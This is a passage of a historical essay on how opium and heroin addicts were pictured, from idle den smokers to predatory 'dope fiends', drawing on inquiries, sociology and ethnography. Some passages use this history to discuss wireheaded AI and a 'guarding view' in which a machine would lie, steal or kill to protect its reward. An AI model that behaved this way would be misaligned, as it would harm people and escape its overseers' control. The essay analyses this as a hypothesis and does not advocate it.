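Day thought few of these people were labourers or businessmen. He listed professional and literary men, people with long nervous illnesses, overworked women and prostitutes. The Civil War had added wounded soldiers, released prisoners, and the wives and mothers of the dead.

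Newspaper estimates of the number of smokers were much lower. Lee's *Chinatown's Opium Dens* cites the *San Francisco Call*, which in the late 1880s counted about 300 dens in the city and roughly 3,000 heavy smokers, as well as many occasional ones. The *Call*'s figure and Day's national total of opium-eaters are both guesses, made some twenty years apart, and the *Call*'s covers only one city. Still, San Francisco was the centre of the alarm, and the *Call*'s count of heavy smokers there was less than a twentieth of Day's total.

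The people at home were probably taking more of the drug, too. Brecher explains that smoking opium contained less than 9% morphine and only about a tenth of this entered the vapour, so a person who smoked 80 grains would inhale at most about 0.7 grains of morphine. One of Day's contributors, who first took opium on a doctor's advice, ate 80 grains of good Turkish opium every day and so swallowed several grains of morphine.

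This man's habit lasted nearly fifteen years. By the end he noticed a growing "aversion to labor of any kind", much the same fault that reformers found in opium smokers. But he could still travel to another state with a party of gentlemen. While there he cut his dose by a quarter, which made him too restless to stay long in one position. Campaigners could have cited his case to argue that opium causes idleness, years before San Francisco banned the dens.

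Doctors and officials sometimes warned about opium use at home. The Los Angeles Times article *Regulations sought on sale of opium* reports that in 1889 the Los Angeles health officer wanted to require a prescription after he found a young woman from "a very respectable family" who had started taking opium for fun and couldn't stop. But federal law long treated people who smoked opium differently from those who took it as medicine. In 1906, Congress required patent medicine labels to state how much opium the medicines contained. Three years later, it banned imports of opium for smoking and expressly allowed imports for medicine.

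Race does not explain all of this difference. Patients who took laudanum in their bedrooms were out of sight, and many people thought relief from pain was a better reason for taking a drug than pleasure. White emphasises the second distinction, which led people to see patients as victims and opium smokers as villains. Neither distinction depends on how much the users moved.

### Smoking for visitors

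By the 1870s, the dens had become a tourist attraction. Berglund's *Opium Dens in Chinatown* describes how guides, some of them policemen, took visitors into San Francisco dens to look at the smokers. Josephine Clifford's police guide ordered one man to hurry up and fill his pipe because the party wanted to watch. The man said apologetically that opium was no good, then finished the pipe in three or four puffs. Eleanor Caldwell's Chinese guide smoked a little to demonstrate, and Caldwell and her companions wiped the mouthpiece and tried the pipe.

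The people in these accounts were mostly real smokers or guides, but they sometimes smoked because someone told them to. Berglund notes that they might receive money or drugs in return. A visitor who asked for a demonstration would see someone lie down and smoke, whatever that person had been doing earlier.

Visitors could also mistake annoyance for torpor. Caldwell described men curled up in a trance, some with their backs to her, and others who glared. Any of them might have been heavily drugged, but some may also have turned away because tourists kept coming into the room where they slept. A writer for the *Cornhill Magazine* had a much livelier visit because he came to buy a pipe for his collection. Within two minutes the room was full, and everyone who could speak English was advising him on which one to choose.

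Some opium dens in New York were staged for tourists. According to popular histories of the city, a Chinatown guide named Chuck Connors showed visitors a fake den where a man called Georgie Yee and a woman called Lulu played the addicts. D. W. Griffith made a comedy about this trade, *The Deceived Slumming Party* (1908), in which guides take tourists through a fake Chinatown. The fakes were evidently well enough known by then for a film audience to understand the joke.

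### The reclining pose

Pictures shaped how people who never toured an opium den imagined one. The 1881 engraving *American Opium-Smokers*, held by the National Library of Medicine, shows several people in a New York den, some lying on cots and others sitting up, while a man brings in a glass on a tray. In 1892, the San Francisco photographer I. W. Taber copyrighted a picture of two white women in a den, one smoking and the other apparently asleep, with an Asian man leering at them. The picture combines fears of stupor, seduction and racial mixing. Berglund thinks Taber probably staged it.

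Riis and two colleagues, Richard Hoe Lawrence and Henry Piffard, photographed New York's slums. Their pictures include *Chinatown, Smoking opium in a joint*, held by the Museum of the City of New York. Publishers also sold such scenes as souvenirs. *An Opium Den, Chinatown, San Francisco, Cal*, held by the New York Public Library, dates from 1898.

Opium smokers always lay on their sides to smoke because they had to keep the pipe over a small lamp and prepare the drug as they went, according to the history column Offbeat Oregon. W. H. Gleadell, another of Berglund's tourists, watched a man pick up a little opium on a steel needle and twist it carefully over the flame until it was dry enough to smoke. In a photograph, a man doing this could look about as idle as one who had finished his last pipe and fallen asleep.

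## What inquiries found about opium smokers in India and China

Missionaries in China believed that opium smokers became beggars and died young, and they spread such accounts to persuade Britain to stop selling Indian opium to the Chinese. In 1893 Parliament called for a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, to investigate opium in India. Its members questioned hundreds of people about how opium users lived, and historians still disagree about how far to trust the answers.

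### Twelve pictures of a smoker's ruin

*The Chinese Opium-Smoker*, an illustrated pamphlet, sold in London for sixpence. SOAS's library catalogue dates it to 1877 and lists Benjamin Broomhall of the China Inland Mission, a Protestant missionary society, as the probable writer. The pictures were Chinese, and Wellcome Collection describes a later edition as facsimiles of "native drawings" with a translation of the Chinese text. According to Google Arts & Culture, the Canton artist Sunqua, who painted for European buyers, had already shown a smoker's decline in six pictures by 1838, in the style of William Hogarth's *A Rake's Progress*.

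In the pamphlet's first picture, a gentleman reclines with his pipe on a couch in his mansion. In the second, his wife kneels and begs him to stop, while his child runs off with the pipe. By the third, he sleeps all day and hires singers to get him through the night, and his books lie unread on the table. His wife starts writing out quotations and drawing in ink for money. Creditors threaten the family property. When his wife smashes his lamp and tray, he beats her with a bamboo stick until an old servant stops him.

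The family's wealth has paid for the opium until the seventh picture, where the mansion has gone and the smoker lives in a shed with hardly any roof. He pawns his clothes and then begs. In the tenth, dogs chase him as he runs away with a bucket and a hat that he has probably stolen. Nobody will take him in for a night, because his craving would "compel him to rob his benefactor before morning". At the end he swaps his only shirt for a little opium and goes to a cave to die.

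Only the opening picture looks much like the inert addict, and it shows a rich man at the start of his habit. He neglects his books and his family early on, but he never stops trying to get opium, and this takes more effort as his money runs out. The reformers who sold this pamphlet wanted readers to see that opium had made him useless to everybody else, but they didn't claim that it had left him with nothing to do.

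Other missionaries concentrated on the smoker's body. Dikötter (2003), in *Patient Zero*, a lecture on what he calls the myth of China's opium plague, quotes George Lay of the British and Foreign Bible Society on the typical smoker's "lank and shrivelled limbs, tottering gait, sallow visage". The pamphlet's writer treats Sir Thomas Wade, the British minister in Peking, as a decisive witness because Wade thought opium far worse for China than gin and whisky were for Britain. One of Wade's reasons was that opium, unlike drink, left no outward signs that would damage a smoker's reputation. If Wade was right, Lay could have missed many smokers, and his description covered only those he could recognise.

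### The Royal Commission on Opium

Quaker reformers founded the Society for the Suppression of the Opium Trade in 1874, and its supporters in Parliament spent years trying to end the trade. In June 1893 they proposed a commission to work out how India could manage without opium revenue. The prime minister, William Gladstone, replaced their motion with his own. *Opium and the British Indian Empire* (Richards, 2002) explains that under the new motion the Commission had to consider whether India should ban opium except as medicine, which reopened a question the reformers considered settled. The Commission also had to report on how opium affected "the moral and physical condition of the people" of India, and on what Indians wanted. The motion didn't mention smokers in China, who had been the reformers' main concern.

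The nine members of the Royal Commission on Opium held hearings on 70 of their 83 days in India. Including an opening session in London, they examined 723 witnesses, 466 of them Indian or Chinese and 257 European. The largest groups were 161 doctors, 133 civil and military officers of the Government of India, and 100 landowners, planters and tenant farmers. The Society put forward 152 of the witnesses. The commissioners also sent written questions to British colonies further east. In a list from October 1893, they asked whether people usually started taking opium to relieve pain, and whether consumers wanted "to get free of the opium habit".

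Sir William Roberts, a physician on the Commission, analysed the medical evidence. Most Indian users swallowed opium in small pills, usually morning and evening. About a fifth took between 2 and 5 grains a day, and about a tenth took more than 40. Beginners raised their dose until they reached a level that suited them, then often stayed near it for life. A Calcutta doctor had studied 215 long-term users and thought them as healthy as other Indians. Seventy-six were over sixty, but he studied only living users, so his figures don't show how many others had died young.

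Roberts also examined twenty soldiers at Ambala in northern India to see whether he could tell which ten of them took opium. Richards wrote that he "entirely failed", though the ten took 4 to 8 grains a day. These were low doses, and the army would presumably have discharged anyone who couldn't march. Still, the test shows that a doctor looking for signs of opium could miss them in men who took it every day.

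Roberts did find inert addicts. He wrote that a person who exceeded his own tolerance became "persistently indolent, stupid, and incapable of attending to his business". He called such a person an "opium sot" and thought they were rare in India. He described poor appetite, constipation and wasting, but nothing that sounds like bliss. People who missed a dose could also seem idle, since they became exhausted and dull until they took it. Regular users whose supply stopped when they went to jail had withdrawal symptoms for a few days to two weeks.

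The sales figures fit his view that heavy use was uncommon. Licensed shops in British India sold 27 grains of opium a year per inhabitant. If every regular user took 4 grains a day, these sales would have supplied fewer than one person in fifty, or about one in ten in Assam, where people bought five times as much. Smuggled opium would raise both estimates.

In its final report of 1895, the Commission rejected prohibition. It concluded that opium did not cause "extensive moral or physical degradation" in India and that Indians did not want a ban. It also reported that few Indians smoked opium and that most thought smoking it disreputable. Its best evidence therefore concerned people who ate the drug, and is only indirect evidence about the smokers in the missionaries' pictures.

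### The charge of protecting the revenue

In the 1880s opium brought the Government of India about 93.5 million rupees a year, some 16% of its revenue, so it had good reason to want the reformers to lose. The reformers suspected the government of arranging the Commission's findings. When the Commons debated the report in May 1895, Sir Joseph Pease, the Society's president, moved that the revenue system was still "morally indefensible", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Another member, John Ellis, accused the Indian authorities of using misleading circulars, filtering the evidence and holding back witnesses. Several later historians agreed with the critics. David Owen, in the standard history of 1934, thought the Commission had rubber-stamped the existing system, and Kathleen Lodwick, who studied the missionaries' campaign, denied that the Commission was impartial.

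Private papers that Richards examined give this charge some support. Before his appointment to the Commission, James Lyall, a retired governor of the Punjab, wrote to the viceroy that the object seemed to be to collect enough Indian opinion "to enable the question to be shelved". At the final meetings in Bombay, he lobbied other members and got them to accept his changes to the main resolutions. The government also refused to look for witnesses against opium, saying this was the Society's job.

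Richards nevertheless denies that the report was a whitewash. The Society had praised the Commission's membership as fair, and the commissioners said they turned away none of the Society's witnesses. Arthur Pease, Sir Joseph's brother and a member of the Society's council, signed the report, leaving the radical MP Henry Wilson as the only dissenter. Many Indian newspapers and most leaders of the Indian National Congress also opposed a ban, partly because Indians would have had to pay for it. In July 1893, before the hearings began, a chairman at the British Medical Association sent questions to doctors in India. Nearly all of the hundred doctors whose views the *British Medical Journal* summarised said that opium did Indians no physical or moral harm. The journal favoured the opium side, but the survey was independent of the Commission.

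These replies answer the accusation of fraud fairly well, but they are weaker against the objection that the witnesses were unrepresentative. Nearly all the Indian witnesses came from the elite, and the commissioners had sought out leaders of opinion. A landowner could say whether his tenants brought in the harvest, but he might not know what had happened to a labourer who sold everything and left the district. Roberts's test of the soldiers is less open to either objection, because it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of opium or on what the government would lose.

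### Porters and other labourers who smoked

Some evidence that opium users worked hard comes from opponents of the drug. James Thoburn, a Methodist bishop who represented eighty American missionaries before the Commission, said that opium "takes the moral stamina right out of a man" and that at least half of users took too much. He conceded that coolies, as Europeans called unskilled Asian labourers, sometimes took it to work harder and feel less hungry, but he objected that they then ruined their health by overwork.

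Herbert Giles, a British consular official in China, described something similar in *Opium Smoking*, a chapter of his *Chinese Sketches*. In Formosa, now Taiwan, two porters would carry a man and his box of clothes thirty miles in a sedan chair in eight to ten hours, on the hottest days of summer. At each stage they went straight to where food and opium were waiting. Afterwards the passenger could feel that their step was lighter than it had been half an hour before. They had also eaten and rested, so opium was not the only possible cause. Giles adds that the porters "die early, of course", and compares them to workers in English trades that killed men young.

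Chinese officials had noticed the same dependence. An 1832 edict against opium, included in houghton.hk's *Opium 1836*, a digest of old newspapers from the China coast, says that smokers who go without the drug have weak limbs and running eyes and are "unfit for any activity", but that a few puffs restore them. The officials meant this as a condemnation, since it made opium the basis of the smoker's life, but it also implies that a smoker with a regular supply could work.

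One reply to the Commission's questions from Hong Kong estimated that about half the coolies there smoked opium, and said that all except "a few of the most besotted" seemed able to do their work as well as the others. It also described Tam On, who had been a cook, a boat owner and a butcher. He had smoked since he was twenty-one, and at sixty-two he was smoking about six or seven grams a day, in good health and looking after his business. A British consul quoted by Dikötter reported from Hainan, an island off southern China, that nearly everyone there used opium. He said he had never met the "opium-skeleton" of philanthropic books, only "a hardy peasantry, healthy and energetic".

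Dikötter's most striking example is a Bangkok opium house called the Heng Lak Hung, which had 5,000 permanent boarders in the 1950s. They left for work in the morning, came back in the evening, stripped to their underpants, smoked for a couple of hours and fell asleep on the wooden floors of their cubicles. Opium, a bed and a plain meal together cost them less than half a day's pay. An evening visitor would have seen thousands of drowsy men lying down. Journalists saw the same thing on a smaller scale in London, where many of the smokers also had jobs.

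All these reports describe people who were still working. A porter too weak to carry a chair would have left the trade before Giles could hire him, and boarding-house owners had little reason to keep men who couldn't pay. The reports therefore show that many people combined regular opium use with heavy labour for years, but not how many others tried and failed. To find that out, someone would have had to follow a group of new smokers for a decade or two and record who stopped working and why.

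### How many Chinese smoked, and how much

The missionaries' estimates of the number of smokers were very high. *The Chinese Opium-Smoker* cites John Dudgeon of the Peking mission hospital, who thought that 30 to 40% of Chinese males smoked, 40 to 60% of people in cities, but only 4 to 6% of farm workers. The pamphlet's writer noticed that the figure for all males was hard to reconcile with the one for farm workers. If four-fifths of the population worked the land, the midpoints of Dudgeon's city and farm figures would give about 14% overall. Residents of some cities gave even higher estimates, such as seven-tenths of the men in Suchow. The writer halved such figures to be cautious and still arrived at "some tens of millions" of addicted smokers in the cities alone.

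Newman (1995), in *Opium Smoking in Late Imperial China*, used trade statistics, British consuls' reports on Chinese harvests and the Commission's volumes. He took China's population in 1873 as 350 to 400 million and excluded 40% as children who didn't smoke, which left 210 to 240 million possible smokers. Dividing the opium available by what a smoker used in a day then gives an estimate of how many people smoked, which depends heavily on the figure chosen for daily use.

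In the 1880s India exported about 5,400 tonnes of opium a year, which Richards estimates was enough for 13 or 14 million daily smokers in China and Southeast Asia, at just over a gram each per day. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed dose. The same opium would have supplied nearly 30 million people if the average smoker used half a gram a day, but fewer than 4 million at four grams. If all of it had gone to China, Richards's figure would be roughly 6% of Newman's possible smokers. But Chinese farmers were also growing large amounts of opium by then, so the true share could have been much higher.

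A gram a day was probably a mild dose. Dikötter puts the morphine content of Indian and Chinese opium at 3 or 4% and says that smoking wasted 80 to 90% of it. On those figures, a smoker who used a gram or so a day absorbed somewhere between 3 and 9 milligrams of morphine. A single injection for severe pain is commonly about 10 milligrams, so it is not very surprising that these smokers could work.

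The heaviest smokers were a different case. Newman mentions soldiers in the imperial army who used up to 27 mace a day, about 100 grams. A young man in Soochow (spelled Suchow in the pamphlet) reached 60 mace, or half a pound, and employed two servants to keep his pipes filled. He must have come as close to constant torpor as anyone in these sources, and he soon died. We can learn almost nothing about him from the evidence on Tam On or the Hainan peasants.

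Newman doesn't deny that opium reduced some addicts to a pitiable state, but he thinks it matters more that so many people smoked lightly or not at all where opium was cheap and easy to get. He asks readers to picture boatmen in their blankets sharing a pipe at twilight as well as the ruined addict. He cites R. A. Jamieson, a Shanghai doctor who told the Commission that habitual smokers were rare among the people he asked. Newman finds this remarkable because Jamieson was asking sick people, who had the most reason to take a painkiller, in a city where opium was a major business.

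Dikötter, Laamann and Zhou (2004) go further in *Narcotic Culture*, arguing that opium did little harm to health or length of life and that most smokers used it moderately, within rituals that discouraged excess. In his lecture, Dikötter says that even habitual smokers usually levelled off at seven to fifteen pipes a day, while many others smoked only at weddings and festivals. Preparing each pipe took time, and friends normally smoked together over tea and snacks. Many began because they were ill. Of 1,000 patients at a Shanghai treatment hospital in 1935, nearly 90% gave health as their main reason for taking opium or heroin, although Dikötter acknowledges that some may have thought illness a respectable excuse.

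Dikötter overstates the case when he says there is no medical evidence that opium damaged users' health apart from mild constipation, and that smokers could give it up without help. Roberts's findings largely support him on moderate use, but Roberts also recorded the wasted "opium sot" and prisoners who suffered for up to two weeks when their supply stopped. A few prisoners were already so ill that the jail doctors had to give them opium to prevent collapse.

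Other historians have judged the Chinese case much more harshly. John King Fairbank called the opium trade "the most long-continued and systematic international crime of modern times". He was condemning the merchants and governments who ran it, and his judgment could stand even if most of their customers smoked moderately. Richards challenges the benign view of Chinese smoking more directly. He defends the Commission's benign account of opium in India, but he says that a new drug can devastate a society before people develop customs to contain it, and that this happened in China. Indians had eaten opium for centuries, whereas the Chinese took up smoking it in the eighteenth century. Dikötter thinks the Chinese already had such customs, because opium smoking grew out of the habit of taking tobacco with tea.

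Opium could have ruined many people even if most smokers used it moderately. If only one in twenty of Richards's 13 or 14 million smokers had ended up like the man in the twelve pictures, that would have been well over half a million people. A missionary doctor who treated a few hundred of them would have had good reason to be horrified, but could not have reliably estimated how many healthy smokers never came to the hospital.

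### When smokers could not pay

Smokers who ran out of money for opium seldom lay idle, at least at first. Giles defended moderate smoking and saw no reason to dismiss a clerk for it, but he told readers to get rid of a servant who smoked. The servant's wages probably wouldn't cover both opium and his family's expenses, so he would "squeeze" more than usual, taking a larger cut of the household money he handled, and would probably end up stealing. Charles Aitchison, the chief British official in Burma, reported in 1880 that smoking was spreading among the Burmese and causing much "misery, destitution and crime". His evidence deserves some weight because he worked for the government that was selling the opium.

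According to Dikötter, most smokers in Canton halved their use when the price of opium soared in the late 1930s. This counts against the missionaries' claim that a smoker must have his opium whatever it costs. It also suggests that many of them had been taking more than they needed to avoid withdrawal, or found the discomfort of a smaller dose bearable.

From 1906 Chinese governments tried to stamp out opium, and many smokers switched to morphine and heroin, which were cheaper than black-market opium, had no smell and were easier to hide from the police. The opium houses closed, and some of the poor lost their lodgings. Poor users shared needles, some made from eye-droppers, and got blood poisoning and other infections. Wu Liande, a doctor who fought plague in the Manchurian city of Harbin, saw thousands of morphine users die every year from neglect, starvation and dirty needles. Health workers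 in Harbin and other Manchurian cities buried hundreds of people they found dead by the road with injection marks.

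## Passive and predatory addicts since 1900

American newspapers and lecturers of the 1920s described a "dope fiend" who took heroin or cocaine and, unlike the smoker on the couch, would rob or kill to pay for the next dose. Social scientists later described addicts as passive again, classing them with tramps and drunkards as people who had given up. In 1969 two researchers replied that the heroin users they had studied in New York were busy every day of the week.

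### The dope fiend

In 1920 writers still usually portrayed addicts as passive. Bishop (1920), a physician, complained in *The Narcotic Drug Problem* that most writers showed addicts as weak-minded wretches who took drugs for "languorous delight", and ignored the physical agony of withdrawal.

Richmond Hobson gave Americans a more alarming picture of the addict. A naval officer, he became famous in 1898 for trying to block a Cuban harbour by sinking his own ship in it, and he later served in Congress. *Anti-Narcotics Crusaders during Alcohol Prohibition* reports that he earned $171,000 between 1914 and 1922 as a speaker for the Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned to ban alcohol. After the ban took effect in 1920, he needed a new cause. In 1923 he turned his struggling alcohol education society into the International Narcotic Education Association and changed his speeches very little.

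Hobson (1924), in *The Peril of Narcotic Drugs*, a pamphlet for teachers and parents, says that narcotics first attack the upper brain, where he locates character and concern for others. The addict then cares only about his supply, and to get it he "will lie, steal, rob and if necessary commit murder". Hobson blames these crimes on both the torture of withdrawal, which drives the addict to get money by any means, and heroin itself, which makes him feel like a hero who can accomplish anything. He also says that heroin addicts have a mania for recruiting and plot to addict everyone they meet.

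Hobson's heroin addict has no quiet part of the day, and he is most daring in the hour after a dose, when an opium smoker might be lying down. In a 1928 radio broadcast quoted in *Agency of Fear* (Epstein, 1977), Hobson blamed drug addicts for most of the country's "daylight robberies, daring holdups, cruel murders".

Hobson concedes in the pamphlet that where the drug is easy to get and withdrawal doesn't occur, addicts sometimes go for months or years without their families noticing. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that heroin and cocaine make a person's character crumble within a few months, which a family would surely notice. If the concession is right, much of the fiend's behaviour comes from running short of the drug rather than from taking it.

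Hobson also called addicts the "living dead". He had previously told audiences that alcohol addiction was "scientifically known as living death", and he adapted the phrase to drugs along with the rest of his material. William Randolph Hearst's newspapers, which had about a tenth of the country's daily circulation, used it too, and reported in one headline that a "Street of Living Dead" in San Francisco harboured dope sellers.

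The predatory addict could also be feeble. The Department of Justice's *Radio Address* (1935), which the Attorney General gave for another of Hobson's organisations, describes addicts who neglect their hygiene, lose their vitality and spread disease. Such addicts endanger other people without having to plan anything.

Epstein credits Hobson with creating, for much of the public, the stereotype of the addict as a kind of vampire. That may overstate his role, since the Hearst papers were running their own campaign from 1920, before he took up the subject. A Library of Congress (2016) blog post calls Hobson's effectiveness "an open question".

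### A doctor's reply

Hobson's supporters asked Congress in 1924 to print 50 million copies of an earlier version of his text. The text warned women to have their face powder tested in case somebody had added heroin to it. The Federal Narcotics Control Board objected that it would create hysteria. Lawrence Kolb, a Public Health Service surgeon who was studying addiction, testified against it at the hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Use of Narcotics in the United States*. The government did not print the copies, but Hobson's supporters got the article into the *Congressional Record*.

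Kolb thought Hobson had the effect of opiates backwards. He thought large doses made people lethargic, so an ordinary man worked less and a criminal was less likely to attack anybody. Kolb estimated that there were about 110,000 American addicts, while Hobson suggested there were more than a million. Kolb argued that federal prisons held many addicts mainly because possessing narcotics without a licence had become a crime in 1915.

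The addict Kolb described was partly passive and partly predatory. The drug slowed him down at work, its high price used up his money, and he had to dodge the police and keep low company. Kolb thought all this encouraged the habits of a "sneak thief". He had also known a man addicted for forty years who raised a family.

Later research mostly supported Kolb about violence. Epstein cites medical studies in which heroin produced apathy and reduced physical activity, and a 1973 national commission that found opiate users significantly less likely than others to commit assault. None of this contradicts the claim that opiate users stole, since a person can be too placid to start a fight and still need money for drugs that day.

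By the middle of the century, therefore, respectable medical opinion supported the image of the drowsy addict. The doctors were describing what the drug does in the hours after a large dose, and some of them wanted to calm the public.

### Merton's retreatists

Sociologists also came to describe addicts as passive, but for different reasons. Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, tried to explain why crime was so common in a country where nearly everyone learned to want wealth but many had no lawful way to get it. He sorted people's responses by whether they accepted the goal and whether they accepted the approved means. Conformists accept both. Innovators, such as swindlers, want the money but ignore the rules. Ritualists have given up hope of success but still follow the rules carefully. Rebels want to replace both the goals and the rules.

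The remaining possibility is retreatism, in which people give up both the goals and the accepted means. Merton thought it the least common response. He listed drug addicts under it, along with psychotics, outcasts, vagrants, tramps and chronic drunkards, and described such people as "in the society but not of it".

In Merton's explanation, the person has thoroughly absorbed both the desire to succeed and the rules. Lawful effort fails repeatedly, and crime might work, but the person's conscience forbids it. The conflict becomes unbearable, and the person ends it by giving up both the goal and the rules. Merton saw "defeatism, quietism and resignation" in the result.

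He named addicts in a single list and offered no evidence that they had been through any of this. He also noted that his categories describe how people behave in particular situations, not their whole personalities, so the same person could be a retreatist at work and a conformist at home. In a footnote, he allowed that addicts or tramps who lived by the values of their own group were not retreatists, which would exclude a heroin user with friends, rivals and a reputation to keep up.

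Merton's addict is also an odd model for a wirehead. He stops trying because success has proved impossible, whereas the idle wirehead is supposed to stop because it has succeeded completely. Both may look resigned, but the addict would presumably start trying again if someone offered him a good job, while the wirehead would have no reason to.

### Failing at crime as well

Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin built on Merton's idea in *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960), a theory of youth gangs. They pointed out that a criminal career, like a lawful one, requires contacts, training and someone willing to take a boy on, in this case an older thief. In some neighbourhoods these are no easier to find than a good job. Boys who could find them joined criminal gangs. Others joined gangs that fought for status. Those who failed at both lawful and unlawful careers were likely to turn to drugs, and Cloward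 and Ohlin called them double failures.

This fixed a weakness in Merton's account, which required future addicts to have too strong a conscience for crime. Many young heroin users had broken the law before they took heroin. In the new version, a lack of talent or connections could block a criminal career just as well as a conscience could.

There was little evidence that the theory described addicts accurately. Its main source was Harold Finestone's short 1957 article on young black heroin users in Chicago, "Cats, Kicks, and Color". Finestone talked to them in an office and did not follow them around the city. Critics later argued that much of what he took for heroin culture, such as the slang and the taste for cool jazz, was common among young black men in Chicago whether or not they used heroin.

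Finestone's "cats" were also fairly active. Each had a "hustle", some way of making money without an ordinary job, and took pride in living by his wits. Cloward and Ohlin knew this, but a reader who remembered only the phrase "double failure" could easily have pictured an addict who had stopped trying.

Many people encountered the theory. It became the basis of Mobilization for Youth, a large anti-delinquency project in New York that served as a trial run for the federal antipoverty programme of the 1960s.

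### Taking care of business

The anthropologist Edward Preble and the economist John Casey disputed this picture in "Taking Care of Business: The Heroin User's Life on the Street" (1969). They worked in four poor areas of New York: East Harlem, the Lower East Side, Yorkville and Claremont. About 85% of the addicts in the drug unit at Manhattan State Hospital came from neighbourhoods like these. They interviewed patients in the unit and also spent time with users in the four areas, talking to them singly and in groups.

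Preble and Casey concluded that heroin users' lives were "anything but an escape from life". The euphoria after a dose took up a small part of the day. Users spent the rest of it, seven days a week, stealing, selling what they had stolen, avoiding the police, looking for a dealer with decent heroin, finding a safe place to inject, or hunting for somebody who had cheated them. The surest way to pick out a heroin user in a slum, they said, was by his fast, purposeful walk, like that of a man late for an important appointment.

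Users were this active partly because heroin was expensive and dealers had diluted it heavily, so they had to raise a good deal of money for a weak dose and then start again. But Preble and Casey thought the work had become a reward in itself. They compared the user to a business executive who says he is after money but really enjoys the challenge. Heroin gave men with few chances of an interesting job a reason to get up and a career to be good at.

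Someone who pays for an expensive habit by stealing every day has not obviously failed at crime, which is a serious problem for the idea of double failure. A defender could answer that petty thieves who keep getting arrested are failures by the standards of professional criminals, and that a person can be very busy and still have abandoned society's goals. The second answer has some force, because Merton defined retreatism by what people want, not by how active they are. But accepting it means dropping the quietism and resignation that made the retreatist resemble the smoker on the couch.

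Preble and Casey looked for heroin users on the street, so they were much less likely to find a user who stayed indoors because a relative or girlfriend brought him heroin. The journalists in the London dens had the opposite bias, since they met smokers only after they had lain down. The interviews with hospital patients helped to correct the bias towards street users, but the patients were describing their own lives, and some may have preferred to sound enterprising.

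Richert (2022) points out in *Taking Care of Business in a Male-Dominated Drug Economy* that women were missing altogether. She interviewed 27 women in Malmö, Sweden, who injected heroin or amphetamine. They too worked hard for their money, by selling drugs, stealing or selling sex, although men refused them credit, left them out of burglaries and paid them less for stolen goods. Nearly half mainly used amphetamine, a stimulant, so the women's hard work is only partly evidence about opiates. Walters, in *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, found that men who used heroin daily also spent most of their time getting money and making the connections they needed.

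The comparison with a wirehead depends most on what addicts do when they can get the drug without effort, and these studies cover only people for whom heroin is costly and illegal. A study of addicts in Kentucky comes closer. *Social Behavior Public Policy and Nonharmful Drug Use* reports that more than nine-tenths of the men there who received their drugs legally were working effectively, and that an addict's work typically improved once he had found a stable source. Steadier men may have found it easier to persuade a doctor to supply them, but that would not explain why the same man worked better afterwards. A dependable supply seems to have given many of these addicts more time for a job.

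### Burroughs and his shoe

The American novelist William Burroughs took morphine and similar drugs for fifteen years. In the mid-1950s he had a fairly dependable supply for a while but did not get a job, and lived in one room in Tangier on an allowance from his parents. In an introduction added to *Naked Lunch* after the novel first appeared in 1959, he writes that he had not washed for a year, that rubbish was piled up to the ceiling, and that he injected himself every hour. He says he did "absolutely nothing" and could look at the end of his shoe for eight hours.

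In the next sentence he says he was "only roused to action when the hourglass of junk ran out". Junk was his word for opiates. The sentence about his shoe, read alone, describes an addict even more inert than De Quincey at his window, though without the happiness. The full passage describes one man who alternates between stillness and searching for the drug, depending on how much is left.

An addict can also be passive and predatory at once. Burroughs writes that if a visiting friend had dropped dead in front of him, he would have sat looking at his shoe, waiting to go through the friend's pockets. In the novel itself, in a passage quoted on the personal website earthli, time means something to the addict "only with reference to his need", and when the need returns, he abruptly intrudes on other people's time.

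Burroughs's allowance didn't last, because his dose kept rising. He recalls realising that the cheque in his hand was his last and taking the next plane to London, for a treatment that got him off the drug. The end of his supply roused him to act, as he said it did, but he acted to give up the habit. Neither Hobson's fiend nor a machine guarding its reward would have spent the last of the money to quit.

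Burroughs was a satirist who liked to shock, and by his own account he remembered the period poorly. He says he has no precise recollection of writing the "detailed notes on sickness and delirium" that became *Naked Lunch*. But he evidently did write them, so he was working on a book for at least some of the time when he says he did absolutely nothing.

Burroughs sat still until his supply ran out, much as an agent that hardly looks ahead would. On the guarding view, an agent would act while its supply was still good, to keep it good. Whether an addict behaves like Burroughs or like Preble and Casey's users, who were always planning the next purchase, probably depends a great deal on how many doses the addict has on hand.

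### The zombie drug

Newspapers again compared addicts to the living dead in the 2020s. Dealers in American cities had begun mixing fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, with xylazine, a sedative that vets use on large animals. Fentanyl wears off quickly, and xylazine makes the sedation last longer. By April 2023, when the White House declared the mixture an emerging threat, headlines were calling xylazine the "zombie drug".

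Many of the pictures came from Kensington, a neighbourhood of Philadelphia where people buy and use drugs in the open. Videos with millions of views show users standing on the pavement, bent double with their arms hanging, hardly moving. Mexico's government used footage of the area in advertisements warning young people about drugs.

Hobson's living dead were terrifying because they hunted for recruits. The people in the Kensington videos threaten nobody, and several could not stop a passer-by from filming them. The same metaphor has been used for both predators and people too sedated to stand up straight, perhaps because zombies in films are slow and mindless but also attack people.

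Street videos from Kensington mostly show the stillest users, because a user walking quickly to meet a dealer or going to work looks like any other pedestrian. The videos also end before the drug wears off. By late 2024, dealers in Philadelphia were replacing xylazine with another veterinary sedative, medetomidine. In a 2025 report published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, doctors in the city described 165 patients whose withdrawal had brought on racing hearts, dangerously high blood pressure, vomiting and tremor. Within hours of losing the sedative, people who might have appeared in a zombie video could not keep still, and most of the patients needed intensive care.

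Surveys suggest that the public has long thought of addicts as dangerous. In the 1996 General Social Survey, interviewers described a person dependent on cocaine to a national sample of American adults. Bruce Link and colleagues reported in 1999 that 87% of respondents thought the person was likely to be violent towards others, compared with 61% for a person with schizophrenia. The description said the user had lost his job after failing to turn up. It also said his friends suspected him of stealing, which may have raised the figure. Cocaine is a stimulant, so people might have answered differently about heroin.

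Arthur Crisp and colleagues reported a 1998 British survey that asked about drug addiction in general. About three-quarters of adults thought addicts were dangerous, and nearly half thought addicts could pull themselves together if they wanted to, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The second answer is closer to calling addicts weak-willed than lazy, but the overlap suggests that people have little trouble seeing addicts as both dangerous and not trying. Both surveys are much older than the zombie videos, which may since have made the image of the helpless addict more familiar.

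### Choosing between two addicts

Anyone who grew up in the United States after the 1920s could have learned about both the passive addict and the predatory "dope fiend". Someone who reasoned about a wireheaded machine from the dope fiend would expect it to lie, steal and perhaps kill to keep its reward coming, which is close to the guarding view. Exposure to stories about addicts therefore can't by itself explain why some people expect the machine to do nothing. They must also have some reason to think of the passive addict instead of the predatory one.

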